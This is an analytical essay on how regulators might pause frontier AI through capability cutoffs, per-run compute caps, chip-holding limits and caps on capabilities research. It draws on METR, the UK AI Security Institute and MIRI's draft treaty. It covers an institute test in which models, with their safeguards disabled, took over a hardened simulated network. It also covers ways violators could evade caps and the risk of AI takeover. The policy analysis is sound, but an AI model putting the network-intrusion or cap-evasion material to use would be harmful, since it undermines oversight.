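METR tried to catch up in November by redesigning its set of tests. In that update, Kinniment and colleagues warned that the relevant abilities were getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR kept the basic method but added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some of these call for judgment about AI research. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then scored.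 In another, models graded philosophical arguments.

On tasks with checkable answers, the exponential trend continued. In the original plot, the length of task that models could finish had doubled every four months. The models did worse on the judgment tasks. They graded arguments less well than people did, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. METR's own rating is slightly more favorable, putting newer models such as Opus 5.5 at "borderline above the bar" for designing evaluations and models from a year earlier at "clearly below the bar". Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on this kind of work to remain difficult to establish. That is a problem for a cutoff on recursive self-improvement, because judgment about what to research next may be the last thing an AI needs to do the research alone.

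A reanalysis of METR's data suggests that the trend in time horizons is more reliable than the estimate of when a model crosses a fixed threshold. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons to include the uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But an error as large as the usual difference between one human tester and another would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, up or down. If horizons double every four months, that shift equals nearly five months of progress.

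Tests can also overstate what a model can do. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six recent models real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, although two of them rank at the top of Epoch's own capability index. A regulator who relied on the index alone might stop a model that is less useful, and perhaps less dangerous, than its score suggests.

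The usual answer to these problems is to shift the burden of proof. A developer would stop unless it could show that the model had not crossed the line, rather than continue until a test showed that it had. Anthropic applied something like this stricter rule to itself in May 2025, when it turned on stronger protections for Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model needed them, but it could no longer rule that out.

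That is a sensible way to treat uncertainty, and it deals with the worst of the problem, because a model no longer passes when testers miss an ability. But once testers can't set an upper limit on a model's abilities, as METR couldn't with Mythos 5, a strict regulator has to stop development there, whatever the model can really do. The pause then starts at the limit of what the tests can measure, so harmless models are no longer guaranteed to stay legal. Better tests would raise that limit, which gives companies a reason to pay for them.

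### From a small network to a hardened one

Suppose the tests were perfect. A model could still pass honestly and be a short step from one that fails.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, builds simulated company networks and has AI agents try to break in. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the institute's small, weakly defended network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both OpenAI models compromised the institute's hardest network in every run they completed, without human help. The institute had hardened this network and had not deliberately planted a way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

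The result needs some discounting because the institute had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network during the attack, and a setup error gave the agents too much access at the start. A bank with an alert security team would be a harder target.

Still, if a regulator had set the cutoff in April at taking over a hardened network, Mythos Preview would have been legal by what looked like a comfortable margin, since it had only just managed the easy version. Less than eight months later, two models had passed the cutoff. A regulator who classified Mythos Preview as safe would have been right about that model but would have missed how soon others would become dangerous.

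The comparison isn't quite fair to cutoffs, because during those eight months several companies were competing openly and training as fast as they could. Under a pause, a team breaking the rules would have fewer chips and fewer colleagues, and might need much longer. But it might also start with stolen or downloaded weights of the best legal model. A cutoff allows any model that falls short of the line, so companies would have a strong incentive to build right up to it.

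### Safety margins

The natural fix is to set the threshold lower, so that a model that reaches it is still some distance from danger. The precursor list in the Sanders–Casar bill describes such a margin in words, but it is hard to say how large the margin is.

Test scores are a poor unit for the safety margin. A regulator might put the danger at 5-hour tasks and set the alarm at 30-minute tasks, a tenfold margin. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so a tenfold margin could be wide or almost worthless depending on where the regulator sets it.

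The first company policies used a different unit, effective compute. This is the computation that went into a model, adjusted for better methods:

effective compute = training computation × algorithmic efficiency

If methods become four times as efficient, a run of 10^25 FLOP counts as 4 × 10^25 FLOP of effective compute. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. OpenAI's draft Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests at every doubling. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, set a target of testing at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

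Each of these intervals between tests implies a margin. If a developer tests after every fourfold increase, the alarm has to go off at a quarter of the dangerous level or below. Otherwise a model could pass one test and become dangerous before the next. In general, if tests happen at every k-fold increase and danger begins at level D, the alarm can be set no higher than D/k.

How much time such a margin buys depends on how fast effective compute is growing. If it grows by a factor of g each year, a k-fold margin lasts

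12 × ln k / ln g months.

The growth rates below are only illustrations, one fast and one twice as fast on the logarithmic scale.

| Testing interval | If effective compute grows 10-fold a year | If it grows 100-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (OpenAI, 2023) | 3.6 months | 1.8 months |
| 4-fold (Anthropic, 2023) | 7.2 months | 3.6 months |
| 6-fold (Google DeepMind, 2024) | 9.3 months | 4.7 months |

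Nobody at these companies would have had to change a word of the policy for the margin to halve.

The companies have since loosened or replaced these numbers. Anthropic's October 2024 revision kept the fourfold step but extended the interval from three months to six. In February 2025, Google DeepMind replaced its fixed intervals with alert thresholds, set so that an early-warning test should trigger an alert before a model can reach a critical level between rounds of testing. OpenAI's April 2025 revision tied testing to releases and to significant systems used inside the company. Anthropic's July 2026 policy also has a threshold for AI-accelerated research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) says she thinks the company has already crossed it.

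A margin of "three months of progress" closely resembles a time standard. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds resemble one even more, because whoever sets them has to estimate how far a model could get before the next test. But the companies were deciding how often to test during their own next few months of ordinary work. A pause authority has to plan for a team that has taken the best legal model and is trying to reach the danger level as fast as it can, and it needs enough time to notice and respond as well as to test.

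The margin also has to stay the same length in time. As the table shows, better methods reduce the number of months it takes to get from a fixed line to a fixed dangerous ability, so the authority would have to lower the line from time to time to keep the same protection. If it did that, and based the margin on how long the most capable rule-breaker, rather than the average company, would need to reach the ability, it would be running a time standard, whatever the law called it. The list of dangerous abilities would then describe the danger level, and developers would have to stop well before they reached it.

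## Limiting the computation in one training run

Regulators who cannot rely on tests of a finished model can limit something its developer knows beforehand, which is roughly how many operations the training will take. For the pretraining of an ordinary language model, engineers use a rule of thumb:

training computation ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

A model with 70 billion weights and 2.4 trillion tokens of text comes to about 10^24 FLOP. An inspector can estimate the same quantity from the hardware:

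training computation = number of chips × operations per second × seconds

Nvidia rates an H100 at 989 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) per second in a 16-bit format. If training runs at half that rate, 1,000 H100s need a little over three weeks to perform 10^24 FLOP. An inspector has to know which chips ran the training and for how long, but doesn't have to judge how capable the resulting model is.

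The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligent AI, would prefer to limit capability directly. But its *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* recommends limiting computation, because outsiders can verify it and it tracks both cost and capability reasonably well. A company that budgets 9 × 10^23 FLOP for a training run is also unlikely to exceed a limit of 10^24 by accident.

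The formulas leave some technical ambiguities in how to count computation, and *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles for resolving them. One ambiguity is the number format, since many chips do twice as many operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. Another is synthetic data. A developer can use a great deal of computation to generate text with one model and then train another model on it. A rule that counts only the second model's training would miss the computation used to generate the text.

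### Lines in existing law

The best-known compute thresholds trigger extra duties for developers but don't cap training. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP to help identify models with "systemic risk", whose providers have extra duties (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). California's SB 53 uses 10^26 FLOP and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Under either law, a company may train a model with a thousand times the threshold compute if it meets these requirements.

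*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that a compute threshold should identify models that warrant notification and closer testing, and that the test results should inform any safeguards. Used this way, even a badly placed threshold may do little harm, because the worst outcome for a harmless model is an unnecessary evaluation.

As training runs use more computation, these laws tend to cover too many models. Kumar and Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU threshold by the end of 2028, and Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either cope with many qualifying models or raise the threshold over time. By contrast, a cap meant to keep developers from building dangerous AI has to come down over time, because better methods let them do more with the same computation.

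### The draft agreement of November 2025

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, is the fullest proposal for a per-run cap. It contains a draft treaty, set out article by article, with a commentary. The team wants to halt progress toward superintelligence, which they define as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, until researchers know how to build it safely. They expect that this could take decades.

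The United States and China would lead the coalition, and each could veto decisions of its technical body. The rules for training depend on size:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report in advance, approval by inspectors, monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

A developer in the monitored band must hand over its training code, give supervised access to all its data, and estimate the total computation. On-site American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing before training starts. The developer may use only methods on an approved list. Inspectors can ask for copies of the model during training, and the technical body can stop a run that shows worrying abilities, so the proposal's compute limit includes a small capability cutoff.

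Scher and colleagues count any training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, so the limit of 10^23 stops companies from training an existing frontier model for much longer. People may still use such models and fine-tune them up to the limit. The technical body can also grant exemptions, some of them above 10^24, for things like self-driving cars, medical technology and safety evaluations.

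To support the cap, owners must also keep any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a monitored facility, and governments must prohibit research that would advance AI toward superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify.

The AI Futures Project wants an immediate pause in AI research and development, followed by negotiations with China. A year after the MIRI agreement was proposed, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) names it, under the label "Plan S", as one possible model for the deal.

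### Why 10^24?

MIRI acknowledges that nobody knows how much computation it takes to train a dangerous AI. Scaling laws, the usual forecasting tool, relate pretraining computation to loss, which is a poor guide to danger. They also assume that methods and data stay the same, but both are improving quickly. MIRI describes its limit of 10^24 FLOP as a gamble that this much computation won't be enough to train a superintelligence with the methods that exist when the agreement begins.

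MIRI argues for setting the cap lower than may be necessary, because a cap that is too high could let somebody build a system that no one can contain. It considers that worse than losing useful AI, possibly a lot of it, to a cap that is too low. It compares the situation to driving in fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake.

MIRI put the cap below the 2025 frontier. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-V3 took 3 × 10^24 FLOP, DeepSeek-R1 about 4 × 10^24 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. None of these was the best model of its day, and MIRI doesn't think even the best were dangerous in the relevant sense. MIRI left the gap to allow for the improvement in methods it expected during the one or two years before an agreement took effect.

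The reasons for the lower thresholds are more practical. Sixteen H100s running at full speed need about a week to perform 10^22 operations, so a hobbyist is unlikely to exceed that threshold by mistake. The same chips would need two years to perform 10^24 operations, or about four at half speed, which is more typical of real training. MIRI hopes that somebody would notice a run of that length.

Arms control treaties offer precedents for numerical limits. A 1974 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited warship tonnage so tightly that navies had to scrap ships they already owned. A fixed limit on FLOP would allow more dangerous training runs each year, whereas the danger of a 150-kiloton test or a given tonnage of warships did not grow in this way.

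### How a fixed cap loosens

Suppose the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor a each year. Then a cap C permits, after t years, what would once have taken

C × a^t

The time until a model that takes M FLOP today fits under the cap is

t = ln(M/C) / ln a

Much therefore depends on *a*. Anson Ho and others at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed falls about threefold a year. They used models from 2012 to 2023 and looked mainly at pretraining. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two other similar estimates, including Amodei's 2025 guess of fourfold.

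*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates about sixfold, based on 179 models scored by the method behind Epoch's capability index.

A third approach gives much higher estimates. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025 to track the least computation any model had used to reach each level of ability by a given date. This minimum falls 16-fold per year under one way of averaging the results and 60-fold under another. Both figures include post-training. The post forecasts a fall of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 200-fold.

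For a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the estimates work out as follows:

| Yearly fall in computation needed | What 10^24 FLOP is worth after two years | Time until a 10^26 FLOP model fits under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 9 × 10^24 | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 3.6 × 10^25 | 2.6 years |
| 20-fold | 4 × 10^26 | 1.5 years |
| 60-fold | 3.6 × 10^27 | 1.1 years |

MIRI wrote its draft in November 2025, so the first year has already passed. At the 3-fold rate, a developer could now match DeepSeek-V3 with a run right at the cap. At the 6-fold rate, a developer could also match DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B without exceeding the cap.

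The bottom rows need some caution. In the discussion under the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one reader finds an annual drop of 16- to 26-fold in the cost of a benchmark score reasonable but thinks it overstates real progress. Later developers can also distil stronger models, an advantage that the term "algorithmic progress" obscures. Catching up is still what matters for a cap, because the authority wants to know when a small run will reach the level that an earlier big run reached. It matters little whether the small run does this with new methods or by imitating stronger models.

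Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says almost all the evidence indicates that the computation needed for a given capability is falling several-fold a year, and perhaps tenfold or more. But it calls the estimates "incredibly uncertain", and relaxing some of the statistical assumptions can change them by nearly a factor of ten.

### Methods that only work at scale

The formula assumes that a is the same at every scale, which probably understates how well a low cap would work. Many improvements help much more in large training runs than in small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example of a method that improves efficiency by 10% at 10^20 FLOP and fourfold at 10^25 FLOP. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the 2025 paper *On the Origin of Algorithmic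 Progress in AI* attributes the vast majority of apparent progress in pretraining to a handful of such methods.

If that is right, some of the gains that companies measure at 10^26 would shrink or vanish at 10^24, and the cap would weaken more slowly than the table suggests. A cap could also slow the discovery of new methods. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest past advances took a lot of computation to develop and validate. Researchers limited to small runs could not easily have found them.

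It is unclear how reassuring this is. A violator under a cap of 10^24 would want methods that work in small runs, not ones that only help at 10^26. The 16- to 60-fold estimates come from the models that reached each level with the least computation. Companies have also already validated many large-scale methods, which a violator willing to break the cap could use immediately.

Progress can also come in jumps. Ho's 2024 paper attributes a 7.2-fold reduction in computation to one invention, the transformer architecture used in today's language models. That is nearly two years' progress at the usual rate. Scher and colleagues worry more about jumps than about the average rate, because an authority might get little warning of one. They also worry that approaches other than deep learning might need far fewer chips and so fall outside a compute cap.

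### Anthropic's figures

Frontier companies usually keep their training computation secret, so outsiders had to guess how much the best models of 2026 used. On December 4, Anthropic's Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that Anthropic also said many of the models used considerably less, and later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

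IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish thinks a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs can miss capable models, and that the rules did not cover the Hugging Face incident because they relied on it. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June it has recommended 10^25. McCandlish said the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

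A pause threshold of 10^26 would be close to useless, because Anthropic could have trained most of its 2026 models without exceeding it. A cap of 10^25 might not be much better. "Considerably less" than 10^26 could mean 2 × 10^25, and if the computation needed to train a given model falls 6-fold a year, a model that needed 2 × 10^25 would need less than 10^25 within five months.

MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP is still well below the compute used to train these models, but the margin is smaller than people had assumed. A frontier model trained with 10^26 FLOP uses 100 times the cap, while one trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP uses only 20 times the cap. A model as capable as the second could be trained within the cap in 2.7 years if the compute required falls 3-fold a year, or in 1.7 years if it falls 6-fold a year.

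backslashN calls the news "really bad" for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying computation, and singles out Plan A, the AI Futures Project's own scheme for an international slowdown. Plan A would publish new algorithms, on the theory that inspectors watch every cluster big enough to use them. If frontier training takes fewer chips than its authors thought, a hidden cluster could be big enough. Another commenter draws the conclusion that covert projects are easier than Plan A assumed and that the pause can't last as long.

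The LessWrong user Vladimir_Nesov replies in the same thread that Anthropic's claim covers most of its models, so the largest could have used more. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that newer methods might produce an equally capable model with 10^26. That would still be far above MIRI's cap, and the abilities people fear most may require a more capable model than Fable 5.0. Nesov also can't tell whether Anthropic was counting 8-bit or 16-bit operations, which makes the disputed figure ambiguous.

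The figures show that outsiders had been overestimating how much computation frontier AI needs, and a negotiator who relied on those estimates would have set the cap too high. Nesov is right, though, that the figures don't show how much computation dangerous AI needs.

### Keeping the cap tight

Starting with a lower cap would allow more time. Each tenfold cut adds about 2.1 years at the 3-fold rate, 1.3 years at the 6-fold rate and nine months at the 20-fold rate. But smaller runs are easier to hide. MIRI notes that 100,000 chips working on a 10^26 FLOP run are much more noticeable than 1,000 working on a 10^24 FLOP run, and 100 chips could finish a 10^23 FLOP run in under a month. A lower cap would also cover more university laboratories and small companies that nobody is worried about, and if it were low enough, inspectors would be dealing with ordinary computing. Scher and colleagues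 warn that if efficiency keeps improving, consumer computers will eventually become dangerous, and they regard monitoring those as morally undesirable even if it were possible.

That is why the agreement restricts research, which its authors call "normally a bad idea". The restrictions are meant to bring a, the yearly gain in the formula, down toward 1. If they cut it from 3-fold to 1.5-fold, a 10^26 model would take 11 years to fit under the cap instead of four. If they fail, the cap loses its effect on the schedule in the table. The research restrictions therefore matter about as much as the level of the cap, which gets most of the attention.

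It is much less clear whether anyone can enforce a research ban. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this work, few enough for intelligence agencies to track. They also propose interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. The list of approved methods helps too, because an unfamiliar algorithm in a monitored run is evidence of forbidden research. But experiments below 10^22 FLOP need no approval, and people can remember a good idea and take it elsewhere.

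Counting researchers also works less well once AI can do the research. MIRI concedes that the restrictions would be harder to verify if AI that can do research became widespread. In late 2025, it thought AI might carry out frontier research by itself within a couple of years.

The authority could instead lower the cap as methods improve, and the draft allows its technical body to propose this. To keep the cap equally strict, the authority would have to divide it by *a* every year, which requires a decent estimate of *a*. With MIRI's own range of 2 to 200, the right cap after one year would be between 5 × 10^23 and 5 × 10^21, and the lower figure is below the point at which monitoring begins. Running the agreement would narrow that range, because inspectors would see how well models in the monitored band perform for their size. Lowering the cap would not affect models trained legally the year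 before.

### The models that already exist

The agreement understandably leaves today's models in use, since it would be far harder to win political support for withdrawing them, and nobody can recall those with public weights. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025.

This means that a violator doesn't have to start at 10^24 FLOP. A team with 1,000 hidden H100s running at half speed would need more than six years to pretrain a 10^26 FLOP model from scratch. But if the team downloaded or stole the weights of such a model, it could use all its computation to improve the model. It would reach the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in a little over two days and exceed it about 25-fold after two months.

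Nobody knows how far that would take them, but the gap in ability between GPT-4o and o3, which pretraining loss can't explain, is a reason to worry.

Scher and colleagues say their plan depends on the world stopping before anyone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, or one that can do much of the work of AI research. After that, governments would have to control the use of models as well as their training. Scher and colleagues considered this condition met in 2025. By December 2026, OpenAI had rated a model on public sale "Critical" for cyberattacks, and AI was doing a growing share of the leading companies' research. A government that adopted the draft now would probably have to add the controls on use that they hoped to avoid.

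Scher and colleagues also discuss the harsher alternative of decommissioning the chips and the factories that make them. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, whereas if it still had the chips, it might reach superintelligence before others could intervene. They chose to keep the chips because people need them to run the models that the agreement allows.

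## Limiting how many chips an owner holds or spends on AI research

A per-run cap limits the size of each training run but not the number of runs. With a million H100s working at 40% of their rated speed, a company could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP every 42 minutes, or 34 a day. Each run would be legal under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, and the company could use the results of one to improve the next. The draft agreement deals with this through inspectors and research restrictions.

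A cap on how many chips an owner holds slows all of its AI work, because a fixed number of chips can perform only so many operations a month, and the owner has to divide them among experiments, training and running finished models. Most research computation goes to experiments rather than the final training run, and a cap on computation per training run barely limits experiments. Kaplan, who reported how little computation most of Anthropic's 2026 models took to train, still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

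But a cap on chip holdings limits how fast AI can progress without setting a level at which progress has to stop. Sixteen chips can perform any number of operations if the owner waits long enough, and better methods shorten the wait. In principle, a treaty could allow more capable models where there are fewer chips.

### Sixteen chips

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. The limit covers only unmonitored chips, so a company could still own 100,000 as long as inspectors watched them. A strict cap on ownership would be much harsher, because a service with millions of users can't run on a few chips.

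Under the draft, chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together on one job. The draft limits a cluster's memory as well as its speed. The memory limit is 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s, so three standard eight-chip servers in the same building would exceed it.

Sixteen H100s, each running at about 10^15 operations per second, take a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins, and about two years to reach the banned level of 10^24. At 40% of full speed, which is closer to real training, reaching the banned level takes five years.

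Scher and colleagues get 7.3 days and two years because they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast, running at 50% of full speed. At 40% of full speed, still in 8-bit, the longer run would take two and a half years, so five years is at the optimistic end of the range.

Sixteen chips can reach the draft's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in 73 days at full speed, or in six months at 40% of that speed. The chip limit therefore does much more to enforce the ban on large new models than to enforce the ban on long post-training.

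### Finding the chips

If a run lasts for years, inspectors have that long to find it through sales records, electricity use or an employee who talks. A violator who wants to finish sooner needs more chips, and a larger number of chips is easier to find.

| Hidden H100s | Time to 10^24 FLOP at full speed | Time at 40% | How hard to find, according to Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 5 years | Likely to be challenging |
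| 100 | 117 days | 293 days | May be quite difficult below this size |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 29 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3 days | Probably fairly easy |

The middle rows are the worrying ones because a violator could finish within three months with about 130 chips at full speed, or 325 at 40% of full speed, and Scher and colleagues aren't sure that anyone could find a cluster of that size.

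They are more doubtful about clusters of 16, and picked that number partly because a lower one would be even harder to enforce. Yet they say the limit might have to fall to 8. Better methods lower the necessary limit every year. If the cluster size that inspectors have to worry about shrinks threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, a limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and to one after two and a half. At a sixfold rate, it would reach one chip in about a year and a half.

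Finding most of the chips isn't enough either, because the danger depends on how many inspectors miss. A government that accounts for 99% of a million chips has missed 10,000, which is enough to finish the banned run in three days.

Barnett (2026) adds in *The Closing Window* that governments might stockpile chips if they expect a ban, and that some keep chips at military sites where they won't want foreign inspectors. Even an honest government would struggle to prove it had hidden none. Barnett thinks control would be difficult to regain once chips have spread too widely to track, though for now most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres.

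The draft gives countries 120 days to find and register every cluster above the limit. Scher and colleagues also consider a staged version, which would cover data centres of more than 100,000 chips in the first 10 days and those above 10,000 over the next 30. That would suit intelligence agencies, which can find the big sites first, but it would also give states more time to hide the small ones.

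### Pooled, rented and newer chips

A hundred owners with 16 chips each have 1,600 chips in total. If these chips worked together as well as a single cluster, they could reach 10^24 FLOP in about a week at full speed. In practice, slow connections between sites would slow them down, but researchers are working on training methods that need less communication. The draft bans both pooling chips in this way and research on those training methods.

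In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues warn that a developer could split a large run into jobs that each obey the limit on cluster size. Inspectors might not notice unless they could add up computation across sites and over time. They would therefore limit cluster size only alongside total computation. Barnett suggests a limit on memory, smaller permitted clusters, and help from internet providers or intelligence agencies. Allowing only smaller clusters would make tracking more intrusive, and a competent adversary might still get past the internet providers.

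A cap that applies only to owners would not cover a developer who rents thousands of chips and owns none. The draft instead applies its limit to clusters, so chips in a member country stay under inspection whoever uses them. Customers in non-member countries could still rent these chips by default, but Scher and colleagues say members could forbid it.

Data centres in countries outside the agreement are harder to deal with. Members would stop selling chips to those countries, but the countries would still have the chips they already hold. Barnett thinks diplomatic pressure, sanctions or the threat of force could manage a few such countries, provided they don't hold too many chips.

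A cap on the number of chips would loosen quickly as new generations got faster, so the draft counts H100-equivalents, and a chip ten times as fast as an H100 counts as ten. But newer chips also tend to cost less and use less electricity for the same work, which makes a forbidden cluster easier to buy and hide. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If the price of that much computing power halved every two years, it would be about $30,000 by 2033, and the limit would begin to affect hobbyists. The draft therefore restricts research into better AI chips as well as better algorithms.

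### A team that starts with a strong model

A chip limit is least effective against a team that already has a strong model. Barnett notes that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about 1,000 gigabytes, so they fit in the 1,280 gigabytes of memory in a legal, unmonitored cluster.

The draft permits this on the assumption that no existing model is dangerous to run or able to do much of the work of AI research. Barnett points out that a model able to do that research could improve AI methods rapidly just by running, without a large training run. Sixteen chips would support only a small automated research team, so the cap would still slow the work, but nobody knows by how much. Governments would then have to watch even small clusters, which is the task Scher and colleagues are least confident about.

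### Capping the research instead

Another approach is to let companies keep their chips but limit what they do with them. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping the share of computation a company spends on "capabilities R&D", meaning research and training that make AI more capable. The company would use the rest to serve customers, run safeguards and do safety research.

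They propose verified compute allocation disclosures to make this checkable. A company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it, how long it ran, what kind of chip it used, and whether its output feeds into training. The company would convert usage of different chips to a common unit, then have AI classifiers and staff sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. It would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them.

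Their worked example shows a company before and after a cut:

| Use of computation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that detect misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

A little of the customer computation also counts as capabilities work, because the company later trains on the results. With that included, the capabilities share falls from 66% to 20%.

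At least one company, Anthropic, can already produce some of these numbers. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three measures the company publishes about itself, and Anthropic promises to embed outside evaluators to monitor them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that the 6% figure covers July 13–20, and that AI-driven research used about 12% of research compute in the same period. These are the company's own estimates for a single week, so they are weak evidence of how an audit would go once a company had a legal limit to stay under.

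In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that almost every plan for slowing AI needs a verified record of how companies allocate their compute. A per-run cap, for instance, fails if a company can do the forbidden run on chips that auditors don't see. Auditors would need a full inventory of the company's chips as well as its logs. Hidden clusters would again be a problem, but a more manageable one here, since auditors would start with a few companies whose main data centres are hard to hide.

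Lifland also prefers slowing research to delaying only the big training runs, because such a delay would let unused methods accumulate, the same overhang that Larsen and colleagues feared a freeze would create.

The basic disclosures would not be secure enough to enforce a slowdown, because a binding cap would give companies a strong motive to cheat. Dean and Larsen (2026) acknowledge this in the longer version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, but they think additional auditing could limit the error to about 6% even under such a cap. If that means 6% of all the company's computation, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%.

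Some of the error could arise without anyone lying, for instance when staff give a project the benefit of the doubt. Dean and Larsen propose that each report describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had classed as something other than capabilities work. They also want the figures to appear in financial filings or another document where executives face real penalties for misreporting. This wouldn't catch a conspiracy the executives didn't know about.

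### What a 15% cap might buy

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would cause a one-year delay in the intelligence explosion, a sharp acceleration in AI progress driven by recursive self-improvement. They call the delay "most likely insufficient to prevent AI takeover". They say governments should use the year to set up something more durable, such as an international slowdown or MIRI's agreement.

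The estimate depends on the cap starting on time and companies obeying it. The AI Futures Project's August estimates for a similar policy depend on other assumptions as well. The group used its own forecasting model and had the rules begin when AI could fully automate software engineering. Companies would then use 70% of their computation to serve customers, 25% for published safety research and 5% for capabilities. The group assumed that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as devoting another 5% to capabilities directly, so the effective share for capabilities was 10%.

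A simple formula gives a rough check on the one-year figure. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computation^0.45

Suppose a cap cuts the capabilities share from 66%, as in the example, to 15%. Research computation then falls to 23% of its previous level. If labour stays the same, progress slows to 0.23^0.45, or about 51% of its previous speed. But the AIs doing research run on the same chips, and if their labour falls in proportion, progress slows to 23%. An explosion that was one year away at full speed would be about two years away in the first case and more than four in the second. A one-year delay is therefore plausible and may be an underestimate.

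The cap becomes less effective as a company adds chips, because it limits only the share of computation spent on research. A company that doubles its chips may also double its research computation. If its stock doubled every year, 15% of the new total would equal 66% of the original in a little over two years. For the rule to work longer than that, the percentage would have to fall, or the number of chips would also have to be limited.

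Tadepalli argues that research computation drives progress more than METR's work on Anthropic suggests. METR attributed 80% of the company's recent speed-up to AI. Tadepalli lowers this share to below 50% by assuming that Anthropic bought more research computation as AI made its researchers more productive. Anthropic had a reason to do so, but Tadepalli infers the purchases from that incentive rather than from data on what the company bought. If the assumption is right, a cap on research computation would limit one of the main causes of the acceleration.

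Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, questions whether computation for safety research has to come from capabilities research. In Gan's economic model, a regulator can instead take computation that customers would otherwise use, mostly early on. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% at full speed to 51% in one case, and from 25% to 14% in another. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research.

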